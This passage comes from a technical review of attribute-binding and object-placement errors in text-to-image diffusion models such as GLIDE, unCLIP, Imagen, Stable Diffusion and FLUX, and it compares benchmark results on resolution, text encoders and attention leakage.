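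Photographs lose much more when they shrink. Zhang and colleagues also used standard algorithms to shrink 100 photographs to grids of the same sizes, again with eight colours, and tested whether software could match each grid to its original. With the best of the three algorithms in their main comparison, the software matched 18% of the photographs at 16×16, 50% at 32×32 and 78% at 64×64. The limit of eight colours, which GLIDE and unCLIP don't have, accounts for some of the loss. Still, a base image is more like a shrunken photograph than an icon, so an object eight pixels wide may be recognisable only from its surroundings.

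The prompt's words influence the image on grids even coarser than 64×64, because unCLIP's decoder has attention layers only where it works on grids of 32×32, 16×16 or 8×8 regions. A cube that fills half the image's width spans 16 regions of the finest grid and four of the coarsest. An object that fills a twentieth of the width spans fewer than two regions of the finest grid and less than half a region of the coarsest. Two tiny neighbouring objects may therefore share a region and receive the same mixture of "red" and "blue". This could cause attribute leakage, although Ramesh and colleagues did not test it.

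For larger objects, a coarse grid can be enough. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion models on 128×128 pictures of two coloured shapes, each about 32 pixels wide. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns each picture into 16×16 cells, which the denoiser groups into 8×8 regions, so each shape is only about two regions wide. The models learned to give each shape its colour and to place the shapes in eight different relations with accuracy the researchers call near-perfect, provided the text vectors contained information about word order. The task is far easier than drawing a photograph, because the pictures use only three kinds of shape, two colours and a plain grey background, but the grid is also much coarser than GLIDE's.

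### What can an upsampler repair?

Developers train an upsampler by shrinking real pictures and having the network restore the originals. Each object has the same color and position in both versions, so the network learns to preserve them. If the base image shows a blue cube on a red one, the upsampler produces a sharper version of the same scene.

unCLIP's two upsamplers can do little else. They receive no caption and have no attention layers to connect distant parts of the picture. They consist of convolutions, which compute each part of an image from the area around it. Ramesh and colleagues also trained them on random crops a quarter of the target size, so during training they never processed a whole scene. They can sharpen an edge or add texture to fur, but nothing in their input indicates that the prompt put the red cube on top.

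Upsamplers may introduce errors of their own when objects are very small. A brown patch three pixels wide could be a dog, a sack or a tree stump. The prompt would identify it, but the upsampler doesn't receive the prompt and has only the neighbouring pixels to work from. It may turn the patch into the wrong object or into something unrecognisable, which a rater would count as an omission.

Nichol and colleagues gave GLIDE's 1.5-billion-parameter upsampler the caption through its attention layers, as in the base model, but with its own, smaller text encoder. GLIDE and unCLIP are therefore not a perfect control for each other, even though both start at 64×64. If GLIDE draws the cubes better, its upsampler could be part of the reason. Its contribution is probably small, because the colours of two large cubes are already clear in the base image. Ramesh and colleagues also found no benefit from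 giving unCLIP's upsamplers the caption, though they don't report a test of binding in particular.

According to *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the last upsampler in Google's Imagen, which goes from 256 to 1,024 pixels, has no self-attention but does have cross-attention to the text. The prompt can therefore still influence what a small patch becomes at this stage.

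### Do models with a small base make more errors?

Imagen and IF, an open model from DeepFloyd, both generate a 64×64 pixel image before upsampling and encode prompts with T5, a language model that Google trained on text alone. Google did not release Imagen, so Ghosh and colleagues could test only IF. They compared it with versions of Stable Diffusion, which denoise latents and use CLIP text encoders.

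The last column below applies the earlier estimate to all of these models. It gives the colour-attribution score each model would get if its only failures were missing objects and ordinary colour mistakes.

| Model | Text encoder | Two objects | Position | Colour attribution | Estimate without binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
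| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| IF-M | T5 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| IF-L | T5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| IF-XL | T5 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

IF-XL generates at 64×64 but makes fewer binding errors than the latent models, the opposite of what we would expect if the low base resolution caused them. Its colour-attribution score is about two thirds of the estimate, compared with about two fifths for Stable Diffusion XL. The three IF models share the same text encoder and base resolution, yet colour attribution rises from 0.14 to 0.35 as the rest of the model grows, so the base resolution can't explain the smaller models' lower scores.

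Position scores are low for every model in the table. Stable Diffusion XL normally denoises a 128×128 grid of latents, but it places objects no better than IF-L and hardly better than IF-XL.

This comparison has several weaknesses. The models differ in size, training data and text encoder, and a good text encoder could hide some of the harm from generating at low resolution. Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent also isn't much larger than IF's 64×64 colour image, with 16,384 numbers against 12,288.

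DALL-E 2, which is based on unCLIP, provides a second comparison. Patel, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ECLIPSE*, list T2I-CompBench scores for it and for Stable Diffusion:

| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.416 | 0.125 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.134 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.575 | 0.546 | 0.637 | 0.128 |

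DALL-E 2 did best on all three kinds of attribute and about the same as the others on spatial relations. But it had about five times as many parameters, 4.5 billion in total against 0.9 billion, which may have made up for any disadvantage from generating at 64×64 pixels.

These errors can also occur in newer models that don't start from a small image. FLUX.1-dev, for example, can denoise a 1,024-pixel picture without an upsampler. Its published GenEval scores for object placement range from 0.20, in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?* (Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), to 0.67, listed by Zhou and colleagues. Even at the higher score, a third of the pictures were wrong.

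### Changing only the resolution

A better test would be to train the same model on the same data at two resolutions. Degeorge and colleagues came close to this when they trained text-to-image models on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, using captions written by another model. They compared 256×256 pictures with 512×512 ones, which Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns into latents of 32×32 and 64×64 cells. Their models included SiT-I, a larger model of the same kind called SiT-H, and DiT-I. They made the 512-pixel version of DiT-I by training the 256-pixel version further at the higher resolution.

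| Model | Picture size | Two objects | Position | Colour attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-I | 256 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| SiT-I | 512 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| SiT-H | 256 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| SiT-H | 512 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| DiT-I | 256 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| DiT-I | 512 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

At the higher resolution, all three models drew both objects more often, and their colour attribution scores rose by three to five points. Most of that rise seems to come from fewer missing objects. Dividing the colour attribution score by the two-object score gives a rough success rate for pictures that contain both objects. This rate barely changed for SiT-I (0.58 to 0.59), fell for SiT-H (0.67 to 0.63) and rose slightly for DiT-I (0.52 to 0.55), which had also received extra training. Position scores improved for one model and got slightly worse for the other two. GenEval's position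 category normally has 400 images, so these changes could be due to chance.

These results suggest that a finer grid reduces omissions but does little to improve binding or placement. They don't cover pixel-space models or images as small as 64×64, so the effect could be larger for those.

Tang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSGen*, varied the resolution without training the image generator again. Their method saves time by generating a small picture first and then enlarging its latent. After each enlargement, it adds a good deal of noise and has the same model denoise the result, with the prompt. For FLUX.1-dev, the average GenEval scores were:

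| Starting size | Score at that size | Score after enlarging to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.584 | 0.594 |
| 512 | 0.652 | 0.653 |
| 1,024 | 0.673 | (not enlarged) |

Starting at a low resolution lowered the score, and upsampling barely raised it again. The second stage in this test was a complete text-to-image model that received the prompt and was far more capable than unCLIP's upsamplers, but it left most errors in place. Tang and colleagues conclude that how well an image matches the prompt depends mainly on the starting resolution.

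The drop at 256 pixels is too large to be chance, but an average over six categories can't show whether it comes from omissions, miscounts or binding errors. The cause may be training rather than the number of pixels. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers often train a model on small pictures first and then refine it on larger, better ones, so it follows prompts less well at small sizes. Starting smaller did little or no harm to other models in their study. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.672 when it started at 512 pixels and 0.676 at 1,024. FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX, scored higher with the smaller start, 0.695 against 0.668.

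### Checking a small draft before the final picture

A small image can also serve as a plan. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DraCo*, adapted BAGEL, a model that can both generate and interpret images, to work in three steps:

1. It generates a 384×384 draft from the prompt.
2. It describes the draft, compares it with the prompt and writes down any correction that is needed.
3. It generates the full-size picture from the prompt, the draft and the correction.

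In one example, the prompt puts a cup to the left of an umbrella, but the draft image has the cup on the right. The written correction is to swap the two, and the final image has the cup on the left.

DraCo raised the GenEval position score from 0.64 to 0.70 and the colour attribution score from 0.63 to 0.76, compared with plain BAGEL. Jiang and colleagues generated one image per prompt, so the gain in position amounts to about six images out of 100. They also trained the model on more than 240,000 correction examples, some specifically about layout, and this training may explain part of the improvement.

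DraCo can repair a reversed relation that an ordinary upsampler can't, because DraCo's last step receives the prompt and a written correction. DraCo also trains on examples whose drafts differ from the intended picture, whereas an upsampler trains only on pairs in which the low-resolution image matches the high-resolution one.

The 384×384 draft shows that a fairly small image can hold a layout clearly enough for a model to check it, but it has 36 times as many pixels as a 64×64 image. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the draft to 128×128, the average GenEval score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They attribute the drop to the draft being too small to express the plan and to the model not seeing it clearly enough to check it. Only the first reason would matter for GLIDE or unCLIP, which don't check their base images. The score also fell, to 0.75, with a 1,024×1,024 draft. The researchers attribute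 this to longer training examples, which meant the model saw fewer of them in the same number of training steps.

### Crowded scenes, small writing and large cubes

A small base image is a good explanation for errors in crowded scenes. In the SpatialGenEval prompt about squirrels in an oak, the falling acorn might take up a fiftieth of the picture's width, or about one pixel at 64×64. An upsampler that isn't given the prompt couldn't reliably turn that pixel into an acorn.

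The low resolution also explains some garbled writing. If a sign fills half the width of the image, the word "learning" gets about four pixels per letter, including the gaps, which is close to the minimum for legible lettering. If the sign fills an eighth of the width, each letter gets about one pixel, and the upsampler has to fill in the rest. Large signs should still be readable, so when unCLIP garbled those, the cause was probably something else, such as the CLIP embedding encoding spelling poorly, as Ramesh and colleagues suspected.

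Low resolution is a poor explanation for swapped colours on two large cubes, because a 64×64 image has ample room for the right arrangement and GLIDE could produce it at that size. Anyone can check this directly with IF, whose code and weights are public, by saving the base image before upsampling. If the colours are already wrong in that image, the error comes from the text encoder or the base denoiser.

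## Does a stronger text encoder cure the errors?

Models that use a language model such as T5 instead of CLIP's text encoder bind attributes better, but they still swap colours and misplace objects. Experiments that change only the text vectors suggest that this is partly because the denoiser doesn't always use the information in those vectors, which already contain much of what it needs.

### One vector per token

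A denoiser that receives one vector per token can use "red" in one part of the picture and "blue" in another, whereas a single vector for the whole caption gives every region the same mixture. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the paper on Google's Imagen, compares pooling the token vectors into one with letting image regions attend to all of them. Pooling by either a plain or an attention-weighted average gave clearly worse pictures that also matched their captions less well. The researchers measured this with FID and CLIP's similarity score, so the test doesn't isolate binding.

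A separate vector for each word doesn't determine which colour goes with which object. Either the vector for "cube" must already include information about "red", or the denoiser must infer the pairing from word order.

### What CLIP's text encoder mixes up

CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so in "a red cube and a blue sphere", "red" can affect the vector for "sphere", but "blue" can't affect the vector for "cube".

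Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, measured how much each token adds to another in a given layer:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Big\rVert.$$

Here $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in attention head $h$, $v^h_j$ is token $j$'s value, and $W^h_o$ converts the result back to the size of a token vector. In "a green bench and a red car", "car" should draw more on "red" than on "green". In CLIP's last layer, the second object drew more on the wrong colour in 65.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% in the language model Llama 3. T5 also made fewer such errors than CLIP. Llama 3 processes text from left to right, as CLIP does, so the direction alone can't be the cause.

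Correcting the attention weights in CLIP's last three layers so that "car" no longer attended to "green" improved colour scores by a surprisingly small 2.93%.

The last layers may be the wrong place to intervene, because objects seem to pick up their attributes in the earliest layers. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, hid an attribute word from the other tokens in one layer of CLIP at a time. Hiding it in the first layer raised the share of pictures that lacked the requested attribute or object by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a middle layer.

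However, attention in the first layer mostly follows the distance between words. In one of the CLIP encoders tested, an attribute's attention link to its own object was stronger than its link to the other object about 98% of the time. Correcting for distance lowered this to about 65%, where chance is 50%.

Concepts named later also fare worse. Hong and colleagues checked 220 pictures that contained both objects from prompts with two attribute-object pairs, and the second object had a missing or wrong attribute much more often than the first. To find a sign of this in the encoder, they treated the absolute values of a token vector's $d$ numbers as shares $p_j$ of their total and computed the normalised entropy

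$$H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_j \log p_j .$$

The vector (7, 1, 1, 1) has an entropy of 0.68, while (1, 1, 1, 1), which spreads its content evenly, has the maximum of 1. The same noun had higher entropy when it came later in the prompt, and concepts missing from the picture also had higher entropy.

High entropy largely reflects how close a vector is to the average direction of all CLIP's token vectors, which carries little information about any one word. When the researchers rotated concept vectors towards that direction without changing their length, the rate of lost concepts rose from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%, and random rotations of the same size made almost no difference. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changed only the vectors.

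### Imagen and T5

Google announced Imagen in May 2022, a month after OpenAI published unCLIP. Imagen's text encoder is the encoder half of T5-XXL, with 4.6 billion parameters. Google had trained T5 on about 800 gigabytes of text to restore missing pieces. The encoder stayed frozen while the denoiser trained, so the researchers could compute the text vectors once and store them.

The Imagen paper compared text encoders of different sizes and denoisers of 300 million to 2 billion parameters, and concluded that enlarging the encoder helped much more. But it judged this by FID and CLIP's similarity score, and CLIP is poor at detecting swapped colours. Among the three IF models, which share a T5 encoder, the larger ones did better on colour attribution. A larger denoiser therefore seems to help considerably with attribute binding, even if it adds less to overall caption match.

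For harder tests, the researchers wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. "Colors" includes "A black apple and a green backpack", and "Positional" includes "A car on the left of a bus". For each prompt, raters compared eight pictures from one model with eight from another and could say they had no preference. Each category had 25 raters.

The cleanest comparison used two versions of the 64×64 model, one with T5-XXL and the other with CLIP's text encoder. Both had one-billion-parameter denoisers. The two encoders had performed about equally on captions of everyday photographs, but on DrawBench, raters judged that the T5 version matched the prompts better in all 11 categories. T5-XXL is many times larger than CLIP's text encoder, so its advantage could come from its size as well as from its training on text.

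Making the text encoder larger is not enough on its own, though. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports a score of 0.741 for T5-XXL and 0.622 for a CLIP text encoder. Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse than T5-XXL, which the study lists at 4.7 billion, when the image generator received only their last layer's output.

Raters also used DrawBench to compare the finished Imagen with other systems. For matching the prompt, they clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 in 7 of the 11 categories and to GLIDE in 8. Imagen's lead over DALL-E 2 was large for colours and positions, the categories closest to binding and placement. Raters slightly favoured DALL-E 2 on a set of difficult prompts by Gary Marcus and colleagues, such as "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring". Both models also struggled with prompts containing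 reversed roles or other conflicts, such as "A horse riding an astronaut".

These systems differ in far more than their encoders, including their training data, so the result can't show how much T5 contributed. Google's researchers also observed that GLIDE was considerably better than DALL-E 2 at giving objects the right colours, for example with "A yellow book and a red vase". The GLIDE pictures presumably came from the full model, not the small public one, because OpenAI's researchers supplied them. Google's observation used different prompts and outside raters, and it supports OpenAI's own observation about the red and blue cubes, although the raters compared each model with Imagen and didn't compare GLIDE with DALL-E 2 directly.

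### Changing the text vectors and nothing else

Zarei and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could bind attributes correctly if given better text vectors. They froze the denoiser and started from CLIP's vectors for a prompt such as "a red book and a yellow table". They then adjusted the vectors by gradient descent to reduce the ordinary denoising loss on good pictures of that scene. The colour score rose from 0.36 to 0.75, which shows that the denoiser could already draw these scenes.

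This result is an upper limit, because the method needs correct pictures of each scene in advance. The optimised vectors may also encode those particular pictures rather than the pairing in general.

WiCLP, the method that Zarei and colleagues propose, learns one correction for all prompts. It is a linear map that computes each new token vector from the old vectors in a window around it:

$$c'_i = W^{T}\,[\,c_{i-s};\,\dots;\,c_i;\,\dots;\,c_{i+s}\,] + b.$$

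Training changes only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. The window covers $s$ tokens on each side, so the embedding of "red" can include information from the "cube" that follows it, which isn't possible in CLIP's own encoder.

The training pictures came from three existing generators. For each prompt, the researchers made 210 pictures and kept the 30 that scored best on T2I-CompBench's question-based test. The table gives scores on that benchmark for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

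| Text vectors | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own | 0.3765 | 0.4156 | 0.3576 |
| Linear map, each token separately | 0.4837 | 0.5312 | 0.4307 |
| WiCLP | 0.5383 | 0.5671 | 0.4527 |
| Optimised for each prompt | 0.7513 | 0.7254 | 0.5873 |

This linear map is the same for every prompt and cannot work out grammar, so it can only rearrange and strengthen what the vectors already contain. Since it recovers over 40% of the colour gain the optimised vectors achieved, CLIP's token vectors must already hold a good part of the information about which colour belongs to which object, in a form that the denoiser uses badly. Koishigarina and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about whole-caption embeddings when a single matrix corrected most of CLIP's matching errors.

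The scores probably overstate how well WiCLP performs, because its training pictures were selected using the same kind of test. In a direct comparison, people preferred WiCLP's pictures 51.9% of the time and the original model's 34.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. Zarei and colleagues did not test spatial relations.

TIE, from October 2026, needs no training. It strengthens the main components of each concept's vectors, more so when their entropy is high, to prevent omissions. For binding, it moves the vectors of an attribute and its object towards each other:

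$$\tilde c_i = (1-\alpha)\,c_i + \alpha\, c_j,\qquad \alpha = \lambda\,(1-A_{i,j}),$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is their attention score in CLIP's first layer and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. A weakly linked pair therefore moves further. TIE also pushes the vectors of unrelated attributes and objects apart.

The encoder determines only the strength of these corrections. A separate parser, Stanza, identifies which attribute belongs to which object, so TIE's success doesn't show that CLIP encoded the pairing correctly.

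On Stable Diffusion XL, which has only CLIP text encoders, Hong and colleagues raised the colour score from 0.594 to 0.700 and the spatial-relations score from 0.625 to 0.632. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which also has T5, the colour score rose only from 0.784 to 0.794, and the spatial-relations score fell slightly. WiCLP, with training pictures from newer models, likewise raised Stable Diffusion XL's colour score from 0.577 to 0.780 but Stable Diffusion 3's only from 0.816 to 0.821.

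T5 may make up for CLIP's weaknesses in the newer models, leaving less to fix. But those models also have better denoisers, and some of WiCLP's training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3, so that model could hardly learn much from them.

### How much context does the denoiser use?

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. They made the text vectors worse by removing everything that a token's vector had absorbed from the rest of the prompt. For "white" in "a white box on a black box", they averaged the word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. The average contains information about the word and its position but not about either box.

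They gave these stripped vectors to three models without retraining them. The GenEval scores, in per cent, are for full vectors first and stripped vectors second:

| Model | Text encoders | Two objects | Position | Colour attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP and T5 | 82.6 / 77.5 | 27.8 / 23.8 | 52.0 / 49.8 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | CLIP and T5 | 90.4 / 88.8 | 31.6 / 36.3 | 54.8 / 55.1 |
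| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | Qwen3 | 92.7 / 58.9 | 62.4 / 55.8 | 66.8 / 49.5 |

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 bind colours to objects almost as well without context from the text encoder as with it, so the denoiser must be pairing them using the words and their order.

FLUX.2, whose encoder is the language model Qwen3, loses much more, but the losses seem to come from leaving objects out. When both objects appear, its success rate at colours rises from roughly 72% to 84%. Context from Qwen3 therefore seems to help FLUX.2 include both objects, but there is no sign here that it helps FLUX.2 colour them correctly.

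GenEval's prompts are short, and context matters more in long ones. On a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, a vision-language model rated the pictures from stripped vectors at least as good as the normal ones only 42% to 57% of the time, depending on the text-to-image model.

All three models are diffusion transformers, whose denoisers consist mainly of attention layers. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL use an older denoiser, the U-Net, which combines attention with convolutions. With stripped vectors, these two models produced pictures unrelated to the prompt. That may only mean that the averaged vectors were too unlike those used in training.

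In a second test, which is fairer to the U-Net, Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer on the same pictures of coloured shapes, with the same frozen T5 encoder. Pictures generated from stripped vectors were at least as good as the normal ones 68% of the time for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net. The kind of denoiser therefore affects how much of the processing the text encoder has to do.

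Wang and colleagues replaced the text encoder with fixed random vectors in their small models, which generate images of two coloured shapes. These vectors were enough as long as they included word order, although using T5 instead changes how such a model processes relations.

### Rewriting the prompt for CLIP and for Gemma

If a language model represents sentences better than CLIP does, it should benefit more from clearer wording. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same improvements on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP's encoder, and on Sana, a diffusion transformer that uses Google's language model Gemma 2.

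Their method first parses the prompt with Combinatory Categorial Grammar, which gives each word a category that specifies what it can combine with. In "a blue banana and a green vase", "blue" has a category that takes the noun to its right, so the parse links "blue" to "banana". The method then uses this information in two ways. It adds a prefix to the prompt, "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase." It also steers the denoiser's attention so that each word acts on the right region. These are the T2I-CompBench++ scores:

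| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture | Left, right, above, below or near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.417 | 0.115 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CCG Diffusion | 0.742 | 0.558 | 0.704 | 0.305 |
| Sana | 0.680 | 0.525 | 0.641 | 0.314 |
| Sana with CCG Diffusion | 0.807 | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.453 |

With help from the parser, the old model with CLIP's encoder did slightly better on attributes than Sana did on its own.

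The prefix mattered more for Sana. Removing it lowered Sana's colour score by 0.065 points and Stable Diffusion's by 0.021. Steering attention mattered more for Stable Diffusion in most comparisons. Yamaki and colleagues suggest that Gemma can represent an instruction about placement but CLIP represents it poorly, so a CLIP-based model needs direct intervention in the denoiser.

The contrast was sharper for ambiguous sentences. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child may have the telescope. The method rewrites the prompt as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" if the girl should have it, and as "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl" if the boy should. The two versions contain almost the same words, so an encoder has to represent their structure to distinguish them. Without the rewriting, the share of pictures showing the intended meaning fell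 by 18.0 percentage points for Sana and by 4.1 for Stable Diffusion, though the smaller drop could be chance.

Sana's denoiser is also different, and Spingarn and colleagues found that diffusion transformers can infer structure from word order. The contrast may therefore be due as much to the denoiser as to Gemma. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train the same denoiser with each encoder.

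Gemma did not solve object placement. When the researchers removed the part of the method that guides placement, Sana's score for spatial relations fell by 0.122, far more than its colour score fell when they removed the prefix. They conclude that showing the direction of a relation remains difficult even with a strong text encoder.

### Is the information misaligned rather than missing?

Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026) note in *ORCA* that models with T5 still make these errors. They argue that T5 preserves the prompt's structure, but in a form shaped by language, and that the denoising loss never directly rewards a model for matching that structure to the arrangement of the image. On this view, an even larger text encoder would be the wrong remedy.

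ORCA adds a second loss during training, computed as follows:

1. Take one T5 embedding $z_T$ and one CLIP embedding $z_C$ of the caption, and compute $\Delta = W z_T - z_C$, where $W$ is a learned matrix. The difference is meant to isolate what T5 records about the caption and CLIP doesn't.
2. Pass the clean training image through DINOv2, the image encoder trained without captions, and keep the 64 components that vary most between images. Call the result $z$.
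3. Let a small network turn $\Delta$ into a matrix $K$ with 64 perpendicular columns of length 1.
4. Use $K$ to read 64 numbers from $h$, the denoiser's internal vector for an image region, and compare them with $z$.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert z - K(\Delta)^{T} h\big\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose $h$ is (0.4, 0.9) and the target is 0.8. If the caption produces $K = (1, 0)$, the loss compares 0.4 with the target, and the penalty is $(0.4 - 0.8)^2 = 0.16$. With $K = (0, 1)$, it uses 0.9 instead, and the penalty falls to 0.01. The caption therefore determines which part of the denoiser's internal vector must match the image. This extra computation happens only during training, so generating a picture takes no longer than before.

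Hemmat and colleagues compared ORCA with ordinary training and with REPA, an earlier method that also aligns the denoiser with DINOv2 but does so in the same way for every caption. These are GenEval scores for a model of 458 million parameters after 150,000 training steps:

| Training | Single object | Two objects | Position | Colour attribution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.516 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.191 |
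| REPA | 0.638 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.249 |
| ORCA | 0.634 | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.272 |

ORCA scored roughly three times as high as ordinary training on position and colour attribution. Its best average score was 0.291, after 200,000 steps, compared with 0.247 for ordinary training after 400,000.

The model is too weak for us to learn much about binding from these figures. It drew both objects in only about 6% of the two-object pictures, so most of its failures on colour attribution must involve a missing object. If the test used GenEval's normal 400 pictures for colour attribution, ORCA's gain is about 18 pictures, and it could come from drawing both objects more often.

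Hemmat and colleagues tested their central idea, using the difference $\Delta$ between T5 and CLIP, by replacing $\Delta$ with other inputs. FID worsened from 17.3 to 19.4 with the T5 embedding alone and to 19.5 with random input. The difference therefore improves image quality, but they did not report GenEval scores for this comparison. They trained each version only once, on the captioned photographs of MS-COCO, and two runs with the same settings differed by 0.56 in FID.

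Larger models provide better evidence for the diagnosis. FLUX.1 failed about 45% of GenEval's colour-attribution prompts with its full text vectors, and removing all the context from T5 and CLIP made it no worse. If T5's vectors do contain the pairing of colours with objects, as Hemmat and colleagues assume, FLUX.1 did not use that information even though it had room to improve. Spingarn and colleagues interpret the same result more favourably, as a sign that diffusion transformers don't need the encoder to process grammar.

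Hemmat and colleagues have not applied ORCA to a large pretrained model. Training FLUX.1 further with and without the extra loss would test their explanation, if the comparison counted colour swaps only in pictures that contain both objects.

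## How does a colour reach the wrong object inside the denoising network?

The denoiser can put a colour on the wrong object even when the text vectors are good. The colour can come from the prompt through cross-attention, or from another part of the picture through self-attention. Corrections aimed at attention during sampling reduce binding errors and omissions in Stable Diffusion, which is better evidence that attention plays a causal role in these errors than any attention map. There is less evidence from newer models.

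### Following "red" through the picture

A word's attention map is the set of its cross-attention weights across all image regions. The table uses invented numbers for "a red cube and a blue sphere", where the cube should form on the left and the sphere on the right. "Other" covers the remaining tokens, including the start-of-text marker. Chefer and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion consistently gives this marker a high weight.

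| Case | Region | red | cube | blue | sphere | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | left | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| | right | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Omission | left | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| After correction | left | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| | right | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In the leakage case, the map for "red" covers both regions. The right side gives "red" more than twice the weight of "blue", which pushes the sphere towards red. If "blue" also had more weight than "red" on the left, the two objects would swap colours.

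In the omission case, "cube" and "sphere" both have their highest weights on the left. The model will probably draw a cube or a hybrid of the two shapes there and leave the right side as background. After correction, each colour word has its highest weights in the same region as its noun.

Real cross-attention maps show some of these patterns. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined Stable Diffusion's cross-attention scores into a heat map for each word. They found that the maps for descriptive adjectives spread too widely, and that images got worse when a prompt named two things of the same kind.

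A colour word can also change where the noun's attention goes. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, July 2026) used Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier, which adds noise to an existing picture, has the denoiser predict that noise under several prompts, and picks the prompt with the smallest error. For a picture of a carrot and an eggplant, the attention for "carrot" fell on the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot and another object", but moved to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot and another object". In pictures with unnatural colours, the attention for "carrot" again went to whichever region matched the colour in the prompt.

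The prediction error, by contrast, was concentrated on the eggplant in naturally coloured pictures, whichever colour the prompt gave the carrot, and on the carrot in recoloured pictures. Fathi and colleagues conclude that attention follows colour regardless of what objects usually look like, while the error depends on learned associations such as carrots being orange. Consistent with this, the classifier gave an object the other object's colour 64% of the time and the right colour 21% of the time when the colours were natural. When they were unnatural, it gave the other object's colour 34% of the time and the right colour 62% of the time.

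This experiment doesn't show which part of the system moves the attention. "Purple" comes before "carrot" in the prompt, so the text encoder may already have mixed purple into the vector for "carrot". The objects were also in the picture from the start, whereas a generator has to create them from noise.

In a further test, closer to generation, the researchers ran the full denoising process on a picture of a table and a round clock. With the prompt "a square table and another object", square forms appeared on the clock while the table hardly changed. Without the word "square", the clock stayed as it was. The word therefore caused the leakage, though the test covered only one scene.

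### Leakage between similar objects

Even with correct cross-attention, a colour can leak from one object to another through self-attention. Suppose the sphere starts fully blue, the cube starts with no blue, and each object's region takes 70% of its colour information from itself and 30% from the other's region. After one such layer, the sphere is 70% blue. After two, it is 58% blue (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Real layers add their output to what a region already contains, so colours mix more slowly than this.

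Similar objects are most at risk, because self-attention gives more weight to regions whose vectors match. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) measured this by generating a picture, marking where each character was, and generating it again from the same noise while recording self-attention. With two characters, the average response to a patch of the other character was 0.117, against 0.104 for a patch of background. With three characters, the figures were 0.136 and 0.100. The paper links this stronger response to hybrids, such as a pirate merging with another man.

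*Storybooth* (2025) describes the same problem between a dog and a cat in illustrated stories. To keep characters consistent, story illustration systems let regions of one picture attend to other pictures in the series, which makes the leakage worse. The remedy is to let each region attend only to regions of the same character, but this requires the system to set every character's position first. *MultiCrafter* (2025) links attribute leakage to entangled attention regions in a diffusion transformer that generates images of several subjects based on reference photographs.

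All three studies are about keeping characters distinct or consistent. They show that features can spread this way, but not how many colour errors this causes in ordinary prompts.

### Diffuse maps as a warning sign

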